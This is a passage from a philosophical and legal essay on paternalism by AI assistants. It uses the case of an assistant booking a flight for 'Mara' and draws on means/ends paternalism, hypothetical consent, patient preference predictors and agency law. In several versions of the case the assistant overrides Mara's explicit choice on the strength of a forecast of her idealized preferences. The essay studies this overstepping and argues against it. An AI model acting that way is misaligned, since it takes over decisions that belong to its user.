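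A mood can also be part of a person's reason for choosing. After a funeral, Mara might take the late flight so she can have supper with an old friend. A model that removed her grief would also remove what made the supper matter. The assistant corrects her means when it discounts a mood that got in the way of something she was already trying to do, but it comes close to correcting her ends when the mood changed what she was trying to do.

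### When Mara accepts the odds

Suppose that the late flight lands shortly before the last train and that Mara would catch the train seven times in ten. She values the late flight at 10 if she catches the train and at 0 if she has to spend the night in the arrivals hall. She values the morning flight at 8. On average the late flight is worth

0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7,

so an assistant that maximised average value would book the morning flight. Mara accepts all these numbers and orders the late flight anyway, because she thinks the chance is worth taking.

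Davies (2017), in *Paternalism and Evaluative Shift*, points out that some disagreements are not clearly about either means or ends. Two people can agree that an end is desirable, that someone has chosen the best means to it, and how likely she is to succeed, but disagree about whether the odds justify the attempt. A motorcyclist who rides without a helmet may want to avoid a head injury and believe that helmets prevent them, but find the risk small enough to accept. Dworkin's weak paternalist may interfere with means that are likely to defeat a person's ends, but Davies asks how likely that has to be, and whether the answer is a judgment about means, ends or something else.

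An appeal to rationality would settle the matter only if people should be risk neutral, which means caring only about the average value of a gamble. Under expected utility theory, which many people regard as the correct theory of risky choice, a rational person maximises the average of her utilities, weighted by probability. But these utilities needn't equal the values she places on the outcomes. If Mara's utility is the square of the value, the late flight has an expected utility of 0.7 × 100 = 70, against 64 for the morning flight, so she can gamble on the train without violating the theory. Thoma argues that expected utility theory doesn't imply risk neutrality, and that risk neutrality is only one of several permissible ways to pursue one's ends.

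She criticizes a method that some economists have proposed for "debiasing" people's preferences. It relies on cumulative prospect theory, which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1992 to describe how people actually choose. According to the theory, people treat outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, weigh losses more heavily than gains by a factor λ, and give some probabilities too much or too little weight. The economists fit the theory to a person's choices, discard λ and the distorted probabilities, and use the values the theory assigns to the outcomes to calculate what the person should prefer.

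Suppose Mara would catch the train nine times in ten, and she takes the morning flight as her reference point. The late flight then offers a gain of 2 with probability 0.9 and a loss of 8 with probability 0.1. If λ is 3, and she weights probabilities correctly, the late flight is worth

0.9 × 2 − 3 × 0.1 × 8 = −0.6

to her, so she orders the morning flight. Without λ it is worth 1.8 − 0.8 = 1, so a debiased assistant would put her on the late one. It would be making a cautious person gamble for her own good.

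Thoma is willing to grant that preferences like Mara's are irrational if they violate expected utility theory. But an assistant could make Mara's preferences consistent with the theory in several ways, and needn't remove all of her caution to do so. Thoma would permit such adjustments only rarely, and would make them smaller. She also doubts that the fitted numbers measure only how much people value the outcomes.

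Correcting means becomes correcting ends when the assistant changes Mara's attitude to risk. If she thought a seven-in-ten chance was nearly certain, the assistant could correct her means by telling her the odds. But if she knows the odds and has judged the outcomes as she wants to, she hasn't made a mistake about how to get what she wants. The assistant would be replacing her view of how much uncertainty to live with, which seems as much hers to decide as how much to value sleep.

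Revising Mara's values is ends paternalism, even if she would eventually revise them herself. Davies considers people whose values will change greatly, such as someone who cares so much about youth that she accepts large losses in old age for small gains now. He thinks we may sometimes protect such a person's later interests without claiming that her present ends are mistaken, but he calls this strong paternalism because it goes against them. His argument is about serious harm, so it would hardly justify protecting Mara from being tired one morning.

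One can also act on a forecast of someone's future values without overruling her. Le Grand adapts an example from the economist Robert Sugden in which Jane inherits a crate of vintage wine that she doesn't much want. Her father expects her to value it more later. He could prevent her from selling it, or he could buy it cheaply and offer it back at a higher price once her tastes have changed. Both sales would be voluntary. Similarly, a company that was confident in its forecast could buy the morning seat with its own money and offer it to Mara later in the week. If the forecast was wrong, the company would be left with the ticket.

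### Whether there are settled ends to serve

Means paternalism requires some way of knowing people's ends. Critics of nudging say that planners ascribe to people ends they don't have, for example by assuming that they would rather be healthy than enjoy sugary drinks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats this as an objection to the misuse of nudges rather than to nudging itself. Sugden's objection, as Le Grand reports it, is more basic. Paternalists compare people's choices with those of an "inner rational agent", who has the same preferences but never reasons badly, and Sugden thinks psychology doesn't support the idea that people have such an agent within them.

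The philosopher Johan Brännmark argues that the behavioural findings paternalists rely on also count against their view. To say that someone has chosen the wrong means, paternalists have to know what she prefers overall. She may say in a quiet moment that she values her health, yet value pleasure more when she has to choose between them. Paternalists therefore appeal to her idealized preferences. But the experiments that reveal people's mistakes also suggest that their preferences depend partly on how they are asked about them. Thoma (2022), in *Can welfare economics avoid paternalism after the behavioural turn?*, gives the example of an office worker whose choice of milk depends on the coffee machine's default and on whether she has just been reminded to live more healthily. If preferences vary like this, there is no definite set of them to idealize.

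Conly answers that people know their ends but are unsure about the means. Brännmark replies that people can have several ends without having ranked them. Ordinary life allows people some health and some pleasure, so they seldom have to choose between the two as a whole, and have had little reason to decide how much of one they would give up for the other. He concludes that there may be no fact about what a fully rational version of someone would prefer, which is worse for the paternalist than a fact that is hard to discover.

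If he is right, a better forecast won't always help. Mara may care about both money and sleep without having decided what an hour's sleep is worth. The assistant may then choose the morning flight if it starts from her attitudes just after payday, and the late one if it starts from her attitudes just after she has paid the rent, without making an error in either calculation.

Brännmark accepts that some choices are clearly mistakes. He cites Bernard Williams's example of a man who wants gin and is about to drink a glass of petrol, a mistake anyone can see without a theory of ideal selves. Version E, in which Mara doesn't know about the last train, is similar, but version B is not. Brännmark would base government paternalism on goods that help nearly everyone, such as health and income, and assess it across a whole population. This could support a cigarette tax, but it is of little use to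 an assistant booking a flight for one person.

Krautwurm and Wichardt (2025), in *Preferences, goals and implications for paternalism*, look for something more stable beneath people's changing preferences. They distinguish terminal goals, such as a long and healthy life, from instrumental goals, such as eating healthily. People need instrumental goals because they can't calculate how each meal will affect their lives. Their preferences at a given moment come from whichever instrumental goals matter in that situation. For example, Alfons wants both good health and close friends. He usually eats well, but he has fast food when his friends do. This may be his best choice at the time, but someone who had watched him for years could argue that a change in his surroundings would serve his goals better. A planner could then say that she had found Alfons's ends in his long-run behaviour rather than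 inventing them.

This answers the charge of inventing ends better than it answers Brännmark. Mara's record may show that she cares about money and about being rested without showing how she ranks them. Krautwurm and Wichardt suggest averaging a person's preferences across many situations rather than asking her in a calm and neutral state, which they regard as just another context, and a very unnatural one. But if Mara has taken the late flight on half of her trips, the assistant can't tell from the average which flight to book. Krautwurm and Wichardt also admit that estimates of people's goals contain errors, that goals change, and that people may resent interference even when it would help them.

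Le Grand tries to do without an inner rational agent. A government can observe how much people enjoy smoking and how much they suffer from the resulting diseases, and estimate which is greater. But this assumes that most people mainly aim to maximise their lifetime utility, which is itself a claim about their ends. Freud might have rejected that aim, since he chose clear thinking over relief from pain.

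In *On the possibility of an anti-paternalist behavioural welfare economics* (2021), Thoma defends another approach, which judges people's welfare from their choices without supposing that they have hidden preferences. She argues that this kind of framework withstands Sugden's criticism. It would suit an assistant that intervened only when Mara had clearly misunderstood what she was choosing, but it might give no guidance when she understood her options and chose differently on different days.

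### Whose standard makes it a mistake?

In *Internal and External Paternalism*, Ben-Moshe asks what standard a paternalist uses to judge that somebody's values are mistaken. The standard is internal if it consists of the person's own value judgments under suitable conditions, and external if it comes from anywhere else. A doctor applies an external standard by giving blood to a Jehovah's Witness against his will on the grounds that most of society thinks his religion is mistaken.

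Ben-Moshe contrasts this with Mr R., who is paralysed from the neck down after a riding accident. A few days later he asks for his ventilator to be disconnected, and he has full capacity to decide. Two years earlier he had told his wife that he would never prefer death to life, whatever his physical condition. An intern thinks the doctors should refuse, because the trauma has cut Mr R. off from the values he has long lived by. The intern's standard is internal, since it comes from Mr R.'s own values.

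The internal standard can be a person's true self or her ideal self. Her true self consists of her most deeply held and fairly stable value judgments, and the evidence for it comes mostly from her past. Her ideal self is her current self with, for example, a fuller imagination or more coherent values, and the evidence for it usually concerns what she might come to think. The two can conflict, as when Mara's past trips show a deep commitment to saving money that she might abandon if she thought about it harder.

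This distinction complicates the one between weak and strong paternalism. The intern's approach looks like strong paternalism because it opposes what Mr R. wants now, but the intern also claims to be serving what Mr R. really values, as weak paternalists do. Ben-Moshe suggests that weak paternalism may be just the special case in which someone's current self is already her true or ideal self. The phrase "as judged by themselves" is ambiguous in the same way, because "themselves" could mean people's current selves or their true or ideal ones.

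Mara may object to being ruled by an imaginary, wiser Mara just as much as to being ruled by a stranger. Ben-Moshe replies that it matters whether she could come to accept the standard by deliberating from her present outlook. If she could accept it only after a blow to the head or some other non-rational conversion, it remains external to her in an important sense. He thinks paternalism is easiest to justify when the standard comes from the person's own values and she could also recognise its authority. But the paternalist has to give up at some point. If Mr R. talks his situation through over a long period and still prefers to die, his doctors should concede that this may be what he really wants.

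Even if the assistant could predict with complete accuracy what Mara would choose under any conditions, its standard would not be purely internal, because of Gabriel's problem that somebody has to pick the conditions. Ben-Moshe calls his idealization modest, but even its two improvements can lead to different flights. A Mara who could vividly imagine the arrivals hall at midnight might choose the morning flight, while a Mara whose values were more coherent might notice that she always puts her savings first and choose the late one. Both predictions would be accurate, so a designer who chose between them would be adding something that didn't come from Mara, as would a designer who made the ideal Mara risk neutral. Mara could choose the conditions herself, but then she would be giving the kind of instruction she gives in version D.

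But if Mara would accept the conditions, and could reason her way from her present values to the morning flight, the assistant could probably just show her the reasoning. Ben-Moshe recognises that paternalism would hardly be necessary for Mr R. if he could deliberate his way to accepting treatment straight away. But Mr R. may be unable to do that for weeks, and disconnecting the ventilator would be irreversible, whereas Mara could read a message before breakfast. The stronger the evidence that she would recognise the forecast as her own view, the harder it is to excuse buying the ticket before telling her.

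So even with a perfect forecast, the assistant would still be acting paternalistically in version B. Ben-Moshe regards internal paternalism as easier to justify, but still as paternalism. In terms of Shiffrin's definition, he says that an internal paternalist replaces the judgments someone makes with the ones she would make under suitable conditions. Mara could still complain that the assistant had made her decision for her, though not that it had imposed a stranger's values on her.

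## Acting on what a person would choose: hypothetical consent and substitute decisions

A designer could accept that the assistant made Mara's decision for her but deny that it imposed anything on her, because she would agree to the morning flight if she were calm and knew the facts. This argument relies on hypothetical consent, which is consent a person hasn't given but would give under stated conditions. Doctors rely on it when they give blood to an unconscious stranger, and relatives do when they make choices for a parent with advanced dementia. The designer could argue that if hypothetical consent can justify a transfusion, it can presumably also justify buying a plane ticket.

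### Is hypothetical consent a kind of consent?

The classic objection comes from the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who argued against Rawls that a hypothetical contract is no contract at all. Enoch (2017), in *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, sets out the same objection to hypothetical consent. Consent is a power, like the power to sell a house, and it has an effect only when someone uses it. So the fact that Mara would have said yes doesn't mean she has permitted anything.

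Enoch also discusses what he calls the Transitivity Argument. Suppose the booking is permissible because Mara would agree to it, and she would agree because she wants to arrive rested. Then it is ultimately permissible because she wants to arrive rested, and her imagined agreement adds nothing to the justification. This would be awkward for the designer, who cited her agreement to show that the assistant wasn't simply acting for her good.

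Enoch answers with a comparison from chemistry. Several physical structures might make a substance soluble in water. If all of them would have had the same effect on a living cell, solubility explains the effect better than the particular structure does. Likewise, an unconscious patient might have agreed to a transfusion because she feared death, always obeyed doctors or wanted to finish a philosophy paper. If the transfusion is permissible whatever her reason, what matters is that she would have agreed.

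He admits that this reply works better for some conditions than for others. We can ask what a patient would say if she were awake, or what a walker would do if he knew the bridge was unsafe, without considering their reasons. But if we ask what someone would accept if she were rational, we may already be asking what she has good reason to accept. (Enoch thinks the problem doesn't arise if being rational is only a matter of choosing effective ways to achieve one's ends.) So when we say Mara would change flights if she knew about the last train, we are making a claim about her consent, but when we say she would change flights if she gave sleep its proper weight, we are mostly making a claim about how much sleep matters.

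### Having the say and living by one's commitments

Whether hypothetical consent can replace actual consent depends on why actual consent matters. Enoch finds two reasons, both of which people call autonomy: sovereignty, or having the final say over something, and non-alienation, or living by one's own deep commitments.

To show what he means by non-alienation, Enoch compares two unconscious patients who need blood. One is a Christian Scientist whose religion forbids transfusions, and the other is terrified of needles. Neither would consent if awake. Enoch thinks doctors may give blood to the patient who fears needles, but he finds it morally problematic to give it to the Christian Scientist, even if doctors should do so all things considered. He stipulates that both patients would drop their refusals if they were rational, so rationality can't explain the difference. He doesn't think the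 difference depends on how the patients would feel afterwards either.

Enoch explains the difference by how central each refusal is to the patient's self. He borrows the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's idea of higher-order desires, or desires about one's own desires. The Christian Scientist wants to refuse blood and wants to remain someone who refuses it, whereas the anxious patient would gladly be rid of his fear. Giving him blood frustrates a desire he doesn't identify with, while giving it to her is an assault on her self. Hypothetical consent can therefore serve non-alienation, provided the imagined conditions reveal the desires a person identifies with and exclude those she doesn't.

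Hypothetical consent can't do the same for sovereignty. Enoch imagines that his daughter, worried about his health, won't pass him the salt. He understands the risk and insists. Salt plays no part in his idea of who he is, so no deep commitment is at stake, but the decision is his and he has made it. He says that what he would have decided in some other state of mind is "neither here nor there". He takes the same view of politics, where a dictatorship would still be a dictatorship even if it happened to suit everybody's deep commitments.

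In version A, Mara has asked for a trip and left the choice of flight open, so what she would agree to is a good guide to choosing one. It can also protect deep commitments that her request, "arrange my trip", didn't mention. If she keeps the Sabbath and the cheap flight leaves on a Friday night, an assistant that knew this and booked the flight anyway would go against such a commitment.

Version B is much more like the salt case. Few people have deep commitments about arriving rested, so the forecast matters little to non-alienation. Mara has also made her decision, and a decision she would have made in other conditions can't satisfy her sovereignty. The designer's defence therefore fails in version B even if the forecast is right.

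The case is harder if Mara keeps the Sabbath and knowingly orders the Friday flight. Enoch imagines a Christian Scientist who is afraid of dying and asks for the blood transfusion his religion forbids. He thinks doctors should give it, but he isn't sure whether this is because the decision is the patient's or just because it would save his life. Nobody's life depends on the flight, so we can't infer from the example what the assistant should do. On the sovereignty view, the assistant should book the flight, perhaps after checking that she noticed the date.

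Enoch allows that sovereignty sometimes requires a little interpretation. Correcting an obvious slip in a composer's score may respect her say over the music, but not if she is there insisting that it isn't a slip. An assistant could similarly correct a mistyped flight number. In version E, though, Mara's order contains no slip. She meant the late flight and didn't know about the train.

A defender of the assistant could argue that sovereignty matters only because people usually protect their own commitments best, a possibility Enoch leaves open. If that is true, a good enough forecast would leave little reason to let Mara decide. But the salt example counts against this view, because Enoch's complaint about his daughter doesn't depend on any commitment she might have served better.

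### Deciding for patients who can't decide

Medicine has rules for acting on what someone would have chosen. A patient who loses the ability to decide may have left an advance directive, a document stating which treatments she wants. *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?*, a review of the arguments, notes that most people don't write one, and that the directives people do write often don't cover the situation that arises. A surrogate, usually a relative, then has to decide for the patient.

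Under the substituted judgment standard, the surrogate should decide as the patient would if she could. Under the best-interests standard, the surrogate should choose what best promotes the patient's overall well-being. For Enoch's unconscious Christian Scientist, substituted judgment would rule out the transfusion, while best interests would probably favour it. Substituted judgment is nearly the opposite of what Shiffrin means by substitution, because the surrogate is supposed to keep her own opinion out of the decision.

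The two standards overlap in practice, since it is usually good for people to get what they want. Some laws combine them. A 2019 law in Victoria, Australia, directs surrogates to follow a person's will and preferences unless this would cause her serious harm.

*Paediatric Preference Prediction* divides substituted judgment into a factual question, what the patient would have decided, and a moral claim, that the surrogate ought to decide the same way. The usual argument for the moral claim is that following the patient's former values respects the autonomy she used to have. Enoch's distinction between sovereignty and non-alienation helps explain why this is plausible. Medicine accepts hypothetical consent for unconscious patients, who aren't making any decision that others could override. Its main defect, that it doesn't protect sovereignty, therefore matters much less, and the remaining concern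 is mainly non-alienation, which hypothetical consent can serve.

### How well relatives and algorithms predict

Surrogates often wrongly predict what a patient would choose. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (2006), a systematic review, combined 16 studies in which patients said what treatment they would want in imagined situations and their surrogates tried to predict the answers. The studies covered 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates, and 19,526 pairs of answers. Surrogates were right 68 per cent of the time. They did no better when the patient had chosen them for the role or had discussed treatment with them beforehand.

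Surrogates' accuracy is hard to judge. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* calls surrogates no more reliable than chance, which seems too harsh, because a coin toss would answer a yes-or-no question correctly only half the time. But if 70 per cent of patients want a treatment, a surrogate who always says yes will be right 70 per cent of the time without knowing anything about the patient. The same article cites a review in which about 30 per cent of patients changed their preferences unpredictably, so even a perfect prediction of what a patient says today could be wrong about what she would say later.

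In 2014 the bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a Patient Preference Predictor, a statistical model that would estimate what an incapacitated patient wants from what similar people want. According to *From inferring preferences to enabling choice*, they had in mind large surveys that would ask people about imagined medical situations and record characteristics such as age, education and religion. The model would then identify the preferences associated with the patient's characteristics.

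*Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) tested a machine-learning version, using survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland to predict whether each would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. One model used only demographic data, another used the kind of data found in health records, and a third added more information about the person's own preferences. All three predicted better than the participants' partners, with accuracy of up to 70.6 per cent. Although limited to one decision, the comparison with partners is more informative than the one with the 68 per cent in the earlier review, because the review covered many other patients and treatments.

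Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, defend a more ambitious proposal, the Personalised Patient Preference Predictor. It would be a language model trained further on material by or about the patient, so that it could imitate her values. They haven't yet finished and formally tested a detailed prototype. They cite the Swiss study as encouraging, and note that two of its developers, Starke and Jox, had earlier doubted that such a system could soon overcome the technical problems.

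*Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?*, a May 2026 conference abstract by Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues, reports a test of how well GPT-4, an old model by then, could predict a patient's choice from a few earlier ones. Each choice was between two donor kidneys, which differed in how long the patient would wait and how long the kidney would work well or poorly. GPT-4 predicted correctly 75.5 per cent of the time after seeing one earlier choice, and 80 per cent after seeing five. But the 605 patients were synthetic. The researchers had generated them from a statistical model of real patients' answers, which is closely related to the Boltzmann model. Synthetic patients have fixed preferences plus random noise, so the result doesn't show that GPT-4 would do as well with real patients.

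### Whose data, and whose reasons?

Critics of the original predictor object to basing a decision about a patient on data about other people, however accurate the prediction. Suppose eight in ten women of Mara's age and income prefer morning flights. An assistant that relied on this figure would be right about most of these women, but it would have learned nothing about why Mara might want either flight. The critics argue that a forecast meant to respect her values should start from them.

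The objection would have little force if only accuracy mattered. Relatives also fill gaps in their knowledge with assumptions about people in general. The objection is more serious when the group data reflect past mistreatment. *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025) reports that Black and Hispanic patients in its data sources are less likely than white patients to have do-not-resuscitate orders, partly because of historical mistrust and partly because of cultural differences. A predictor trained on such records might infer that a Black patient wants resuscitation, even though the pattern partly reflects other patients' fear that doctors would give up on them too soon.

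A personalised predictor avoids some of this by using the patient's own data. Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, argues that it faces a dilemma. If the patient's messages and records contain good evidence of what she wanted, people can read that evidence directly, with more context than a language model would preserve. If they don't, the model will produce something that sounds like her but at best rests on patterns from other people. This dilemma seems to leave out evidence scattered so thinly through thousands of messages that no relative would piece it together. But it would then also be difficult to tell whether the model had found a pattern in the patient's life or supplied one itself.

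Nobody can check most of these predictions. As Earp and colleagues explain, the patient can't confirm the prediction while she is incapacitated, and she may die. If she recovers, the experience may have changed what she wants. Researchers therefore test predictors on competent people by comparing each prediction with what the person says she would want.

### From patients who can't decide to people who can

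These tests treat a competent person's own answer as the correct one, so an assistant that relied on them to overrule Mara would be using an estimate of her answer to correct the answer itself. A designer could reply that the assistant is predicting what Mara would want if she were calm and well informed, which may differ from her actual answer. But the studies don't show how accurate such predictions are, because none of them compared a forecast with anyone's idealized preferences.

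The usual argument for using predictors of patients' preferences could justify too much. It holds that because relatives are inaccurate, something more accurate should guide or replace them. Competent people also misjudge what they will want, so if only accuracy mattered, the same argument would apply to them. The argument can be limited to relatives only if their authority differs from the patient's own. A surrogate has authority because the patient can't decide, and her job is to work out what the patient would have chosen, whereas Mara is making her own choice when she orders a flight, not predicting it.

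In *AI preference prediction beyond substituted judgement*, Weissglass, Zhou and colleagues (2026) propose that the forecasts should instead inform decisions about a patient's best interests. That is reasonable for Groll's patient Carl, whose surrogate has to weigh his wishes anyway, but not for Mara.

### Supporting a decision instead of making it

Many disability advocates think surrogates have too much power even over people like Carl. They favour supported decision-making, in which other people explain the options and risks and help the person express a decision, but leave the choice to her. A United Nations committee said in 2014 that Article 12 of the Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities requires this in place of surrogate decision-making.

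Barclay (2024), in *Paternalism, Supported Decision-Making, and Expressive Respect*, uses Groll's distinction to separate supported from surrogate decision-making. For Barclay, supporters treat the person's will as structurally decisive, so that it settles the matter, while a surrogate treats it as substantively decisive at most. People often describe supported decision-making as respecting someone's choices, but this doesn't distinguish it, because a surrogate can respect them too, as Carl's does when she declines the feeding tube.

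The anti-paternalist argument for supported decision-making is that surrogates express disrespect by treating people as inferior or childlike. Barclay accepts that surrogates have abused their power and made decisions for many people who could have made their own. But she denies that replacing surrogates always shows more respect, and illustrates this with the case of a woman she knew, whom she calls Rose.

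Rose was fifty and had a cognitive disability, lymphoma and painfully swollen legs. She believed her legs hurt because people shot at them whenever she went out. The people around her spent a long time explaining the illness, but Barclay doesn't think she understood what it was or knew that she would die without treatment. Rose refused treatment, her carers decided they had to respect her refusal, and she died.

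Barclay objects to the carers' reason because it excluded Rose's well-being from consideration. Given how often societies have neglected disabled people's lives and health, she thinks this exclusion could express the view that Rose's life mattered less, even if no carer believed that. She doesn't claim that doctors should have forced chemotherapy on Rose. A surrogate might also have declined it, because it would have terrified Rose.

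Her conclusion about Rose doesn't have to depend on what the carers' reasoning expressed. If Rose didn't understand that she was refusing treatment for a fatal illness, it is doubtful that she made the decision the carers treated as final. Either way, the argument applies to people who still don't understand the choice after extensive help, so it doesn't apply to Mara in version B, who understood hers perfectly well.

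Barclay also uses an example from Viki Pedersen that does involve a competent person. As a prank, Joe tells Ben that he is going to drink poison. Ben makes sure that Joe understands what he is doing, then lets him drink it. Joe could fairly be hurt that Ben didn't try to stop him. The example suggests that deference can look like indifference. An assistant that silently booked Mara's seventh late flight, after six that she regretted, might seem mildly indifferent too.

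An assistant could also offer Mara supported decision-making. It could add the cost of a taxi to the fare, warn her about the last train, or help her work out what she cares about if she can't decide. It could do all of this without knowing what she would choose if she were calmer.

### When Mara can answer for herself

Doctors rely on hypothetical consent when a patient is unconscious and can't give actual consent, but Mara can be asked. If the assistant expects her to say yes, it can ask and have her actual consent a minute later. If it expects her to say no, its only defence for booking is that a hypothetical Mara would consent. Booking early, as in version C, treats Mara as unable to consent when she just hasn't looked at her phone yet.

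Even if the assistant correctly predicts that Mara would say yes, she may not want it to act without asking. Enoch cites the philosopher Japa Pallikkathayil's example of a colleague who is out of the office and would gladly lend you a book if you asked, but would resent your taking it without asking. For such cases, Enoch suggests considering what an ideal version of the person would advise for the actual person. A calm and well-informed Mara might prefer the morning flight and still advise the assistant to check with the actual Mara first.

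Some small favours don't require asking first. Enoch reports an example from Tom Dougherty in which you gently touch a sleeping passenger to wake him when the train reaches its last stop. He would almost certainly consent, very little is at stake, and you can't ask him without waking him. An assistant could accept the free seat with more legroom for much the same reasons. Buying a flight would be comparable only if the morning seats were about to sell out while Mara slept, and even then a free hold would be enough.

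A forecast can also make it easier to ask the person what she wants. Earp and colleagues describe a suggestion by Ballantyne and Style that a personalised predictor could fill in a draft advance directive, which the person would approve or correct while still competent. Mara's assistant could similarly fill in a booking form with the morning flight and wait for her to confirm it. Because a prefilled form is also a default, the assistant should show the late flight and its fare on the same page.

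## How agency law and professional ethics divide decisions between client and agent

Travel agents, lawyers and doctors often know more than the people they act for, and sometimes they can see that a client would choose differently after an hour's thought. Agency law and professional codes have long addressed what they may do in such cases. In law, an agent acts on behalf of a principal, so if a human were booking the flight for Mara, she would be the principal.

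### Authority depends on what the principal has conveyed

The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, summarises American agency law in its Restatement (Third) of Agency, which isn't a statute but is often followed by courts. Under the Restatement, an agent has actual authority to do something if she reasonably believes, from what the principal has conveyed to her, that the principal wishes her to do it (American Law Institute, *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts*, 2006).

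That definition leaves little room for idealized preferences, because it concerns what the principal wishes rather than what she would wish if she were calmer. The agent's belief must also rest on something the principal has said or done to make her wishes known. A forecast of Mara's wishes based on the habits of similar travellers might be accurate, but she never conveyed those wishes to anyone.

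No principal can spell everything out, so agents may fill gaps. Under the rule quoted in Open Casebook, an agent has authority to do what the principal's words imply and what is "necessary or incidental" to her objectives, as the agent reasonably understands them. Someone you ask to repair your brakes doesn't need separate permission to use a half-inch socket, but he isn't authorised to open a laboratory and develop new braking technology. In an example from Riedl and Desai's *AI Agents and the Law* (2025), you tell an agent to send a document overnight for at most $100, to arrive by 10 a.m. He may reasonably choose a $95 courier over the $75 Postal Service if the post has been unreliable lately. If he spends $150, he may have to pay the extra $50 himself.

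Agents also have to interpret their instructions. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, quotes the Restatement's comment that an agent must "infer, in a reasonable manner, what the principal desires to be done". This can mean departing from the literal words or asking the principal what she meant. If Mara asks for the late flight on Friday the 13th and the 13th is a Thursday, a good agent checks her diary or calls her.

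Once the meaning of an instruction is clear, agents must comply with it if it is lawful, even if it is unwise, and they must stay within their actual authority. Kolt also cites a harder question from Deborah DeMott, the law professor who drafted the Restatement. She asks whether an agent may disregard a preference he thinks misguided if doing so makes no difference to the principal's economic interests. Even if the answer is yes, the exception wouldn't apply to Mara's assistant, because Mara chose the late flight for its price.

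The duty of loyalty requires an agent to act "for the principal's benefit in all matters connected with the agency relationship". It governs how an agent uses her existing authority and doesn't extend it, so a designer can't rely on it to justify an agent's booking Mara the morning flight just because that flight is better for her. If the duty did extend an agent's authority, her powers would grow as her opinion of the principal's judgment fell.

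The Restatement does use hypothetical consent in a rule about when authority ends. An agent loses her authority when circumstances arise from which she should conclude that the principal "no longer would assent" to the act. Suppose the railway cancels the last train after Mara has ordered the late flight. Her agent should probably stop and tell her, because Mara may no longer want that flight, but the same prediction doesn't authorise the agent to buy the morning flight instead.

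Emergencies are the main exception. A ship's master could traditionally sell cargo that was rotting in a distant port without the owner's authority if he couldn't reach the owner. An English court applied this exception narrowly in *Springer v Great Western Railway* (1921), after a railway company sold a delayed load of tomatoes because they were going bad. The company had to pay damages because it could have contacted the owner first, as Mara's assistant can contact her almost instantly.

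### Trustees don't take orders

A trustee also manages other people's affairs, but with much more independence than an agent, who is subject to her principal's control. The trustee holds property for a beneficiary under terms set by someone else, the settlor. She must use her own judgment within those terms and can refuse the beneficiary's requests. The father in Dworkin's example, who leaves a distrusted child's share to a sibling to spend in that child's interests, wants the sibling to act much like a trustee.

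Courts have disagreed about whether an adult must wait for property until the age the giver chose. In *Saunders v Vautier* (1841), a young man who was due to receive some stock at twenty-five asked for it at twenty-one. The English court let him have it because nobody else had an interest in the property. In *Claflin v. Claflin* (1889), a Massachusetts father had left his son money in three instalments, the last at thirty. The son also asked for everything early, but the court refused, reasoning that the father was entitled to attach conditions to his own gift.

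Even the stricter rule doesn't support a designer who thinks of Mara's assistant as a trustee. The son had to wait because the money came from his father, who doubted that he could manage it. Mara's money is her own, and no settlor has appointed anyone to look after it.

### The flight under agency law

In version A, "arrange my trip" leaves some choices to the agent. He can consider Mara's budget, her past trips and what she would choose if she were calm and well informed, but only as evidence of what she actually wishes. If he expects her to want the late flight but buys the morning one because it is better for her, he acts without authority, because he does not reasonably believe that she wishes him to buy it. If he can't tell what she wants and the fares are far apart, he should ask.

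In version B, Mara has given a clear and lawful instruction, and an agent who books the morning flight breaches his duty even if she sleeps better. He does have other choices. An agent must make a reasonable effort to pass on facts the principal would want, so he should mention anything relevant she may have missed. He can also advise against the flight. If he can't bear to book it, he can resign, since agents may renounce their authority as principals may revoke it. (A refusal may still be paternalistic, as the £50 loan showed, but it doesn't commit the principal to anything.)

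Suppose Mara reads the message and keeps the morning seat. A principal can ratify what an agent did without authority, and the law then treats the act as authorised from the start. The principal must know the material facts, but silence sometimes counts as ratification. This rule is sensible for settling who owes what to the airline, but Mara's silence, as with any default, is weak evidence that she approved.

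If the ticket couldn't be refunded, Mara might have to pay for it anyway and then recover the money from the agent. An agent has apparent authority when something the principal did leads a third party to reasonably believe that the agent is authorised. By giving a human agent her card and account details, Mara may have given the airline reason to trust him.

Version D is an ordinary delegation. Mara can let an agent pick the flight she would choose if she thought it through, just as an investor can let a broker pick shares. Mara keeps control while the agent acts. Under the Restatement, a principal can revoke an agent's authority "notwithstanding any agreement", and the revocation takes effect as soon as the agent has notice.

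This bears on Mara's instruction to ignore anything she says after midnight, which Groll's distinction left unresolved. If she is competent and tells her agent at one in the morning that she wants the late flight after all, agency law requires him to obey, because his power over her money depends on her continuing assent. The exceptions to this rule protect someone else's interest, such as a lender's security, or keep the agent's authority in force after the principal loses capacity. To bind herself in advance, Mara would need a different legal device, such as a trust, which seems excessive for an airline ticket.

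Agency law doesn't cover everything that philosophers call paternalism. If Mara's agent bought the late flight only because he thought getting her own way would do her good, he would not breach any duty of obedience, but Groll would still object.

### Lawyers, objectives and means

Lawyers are a special kind of agent because much of their work is beyond their clients' skill. Rule 1.2(a) of the American Bar Association's model rules, reproduced in its *Variations of the ABA Model Rules of Professional Conduct* (2021), requires a lawyer to abide by the client's decisions about the objectives of the representation and to consult the client about the means. The client decides whether to settle a civil case and, in a criminal case, how to plead, whether to waive a jury and whether to testify.

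Those are examples, and the New Hampshire Judicial Branch's *Scope of Representation and Allocation of Authority Between Client and Lawyer* stresses that clients can make other binding decisions, depending on the case. The official comment on the Minnesota Legislature website gives the client "ultimate authority to determine the purposes to be served by legal representation". A comment in the Kansas Judicial Branch's *Rule 1.2* says that the line between objectives and means is sometimes unclear, and describes much legal work as a joint undertaking.

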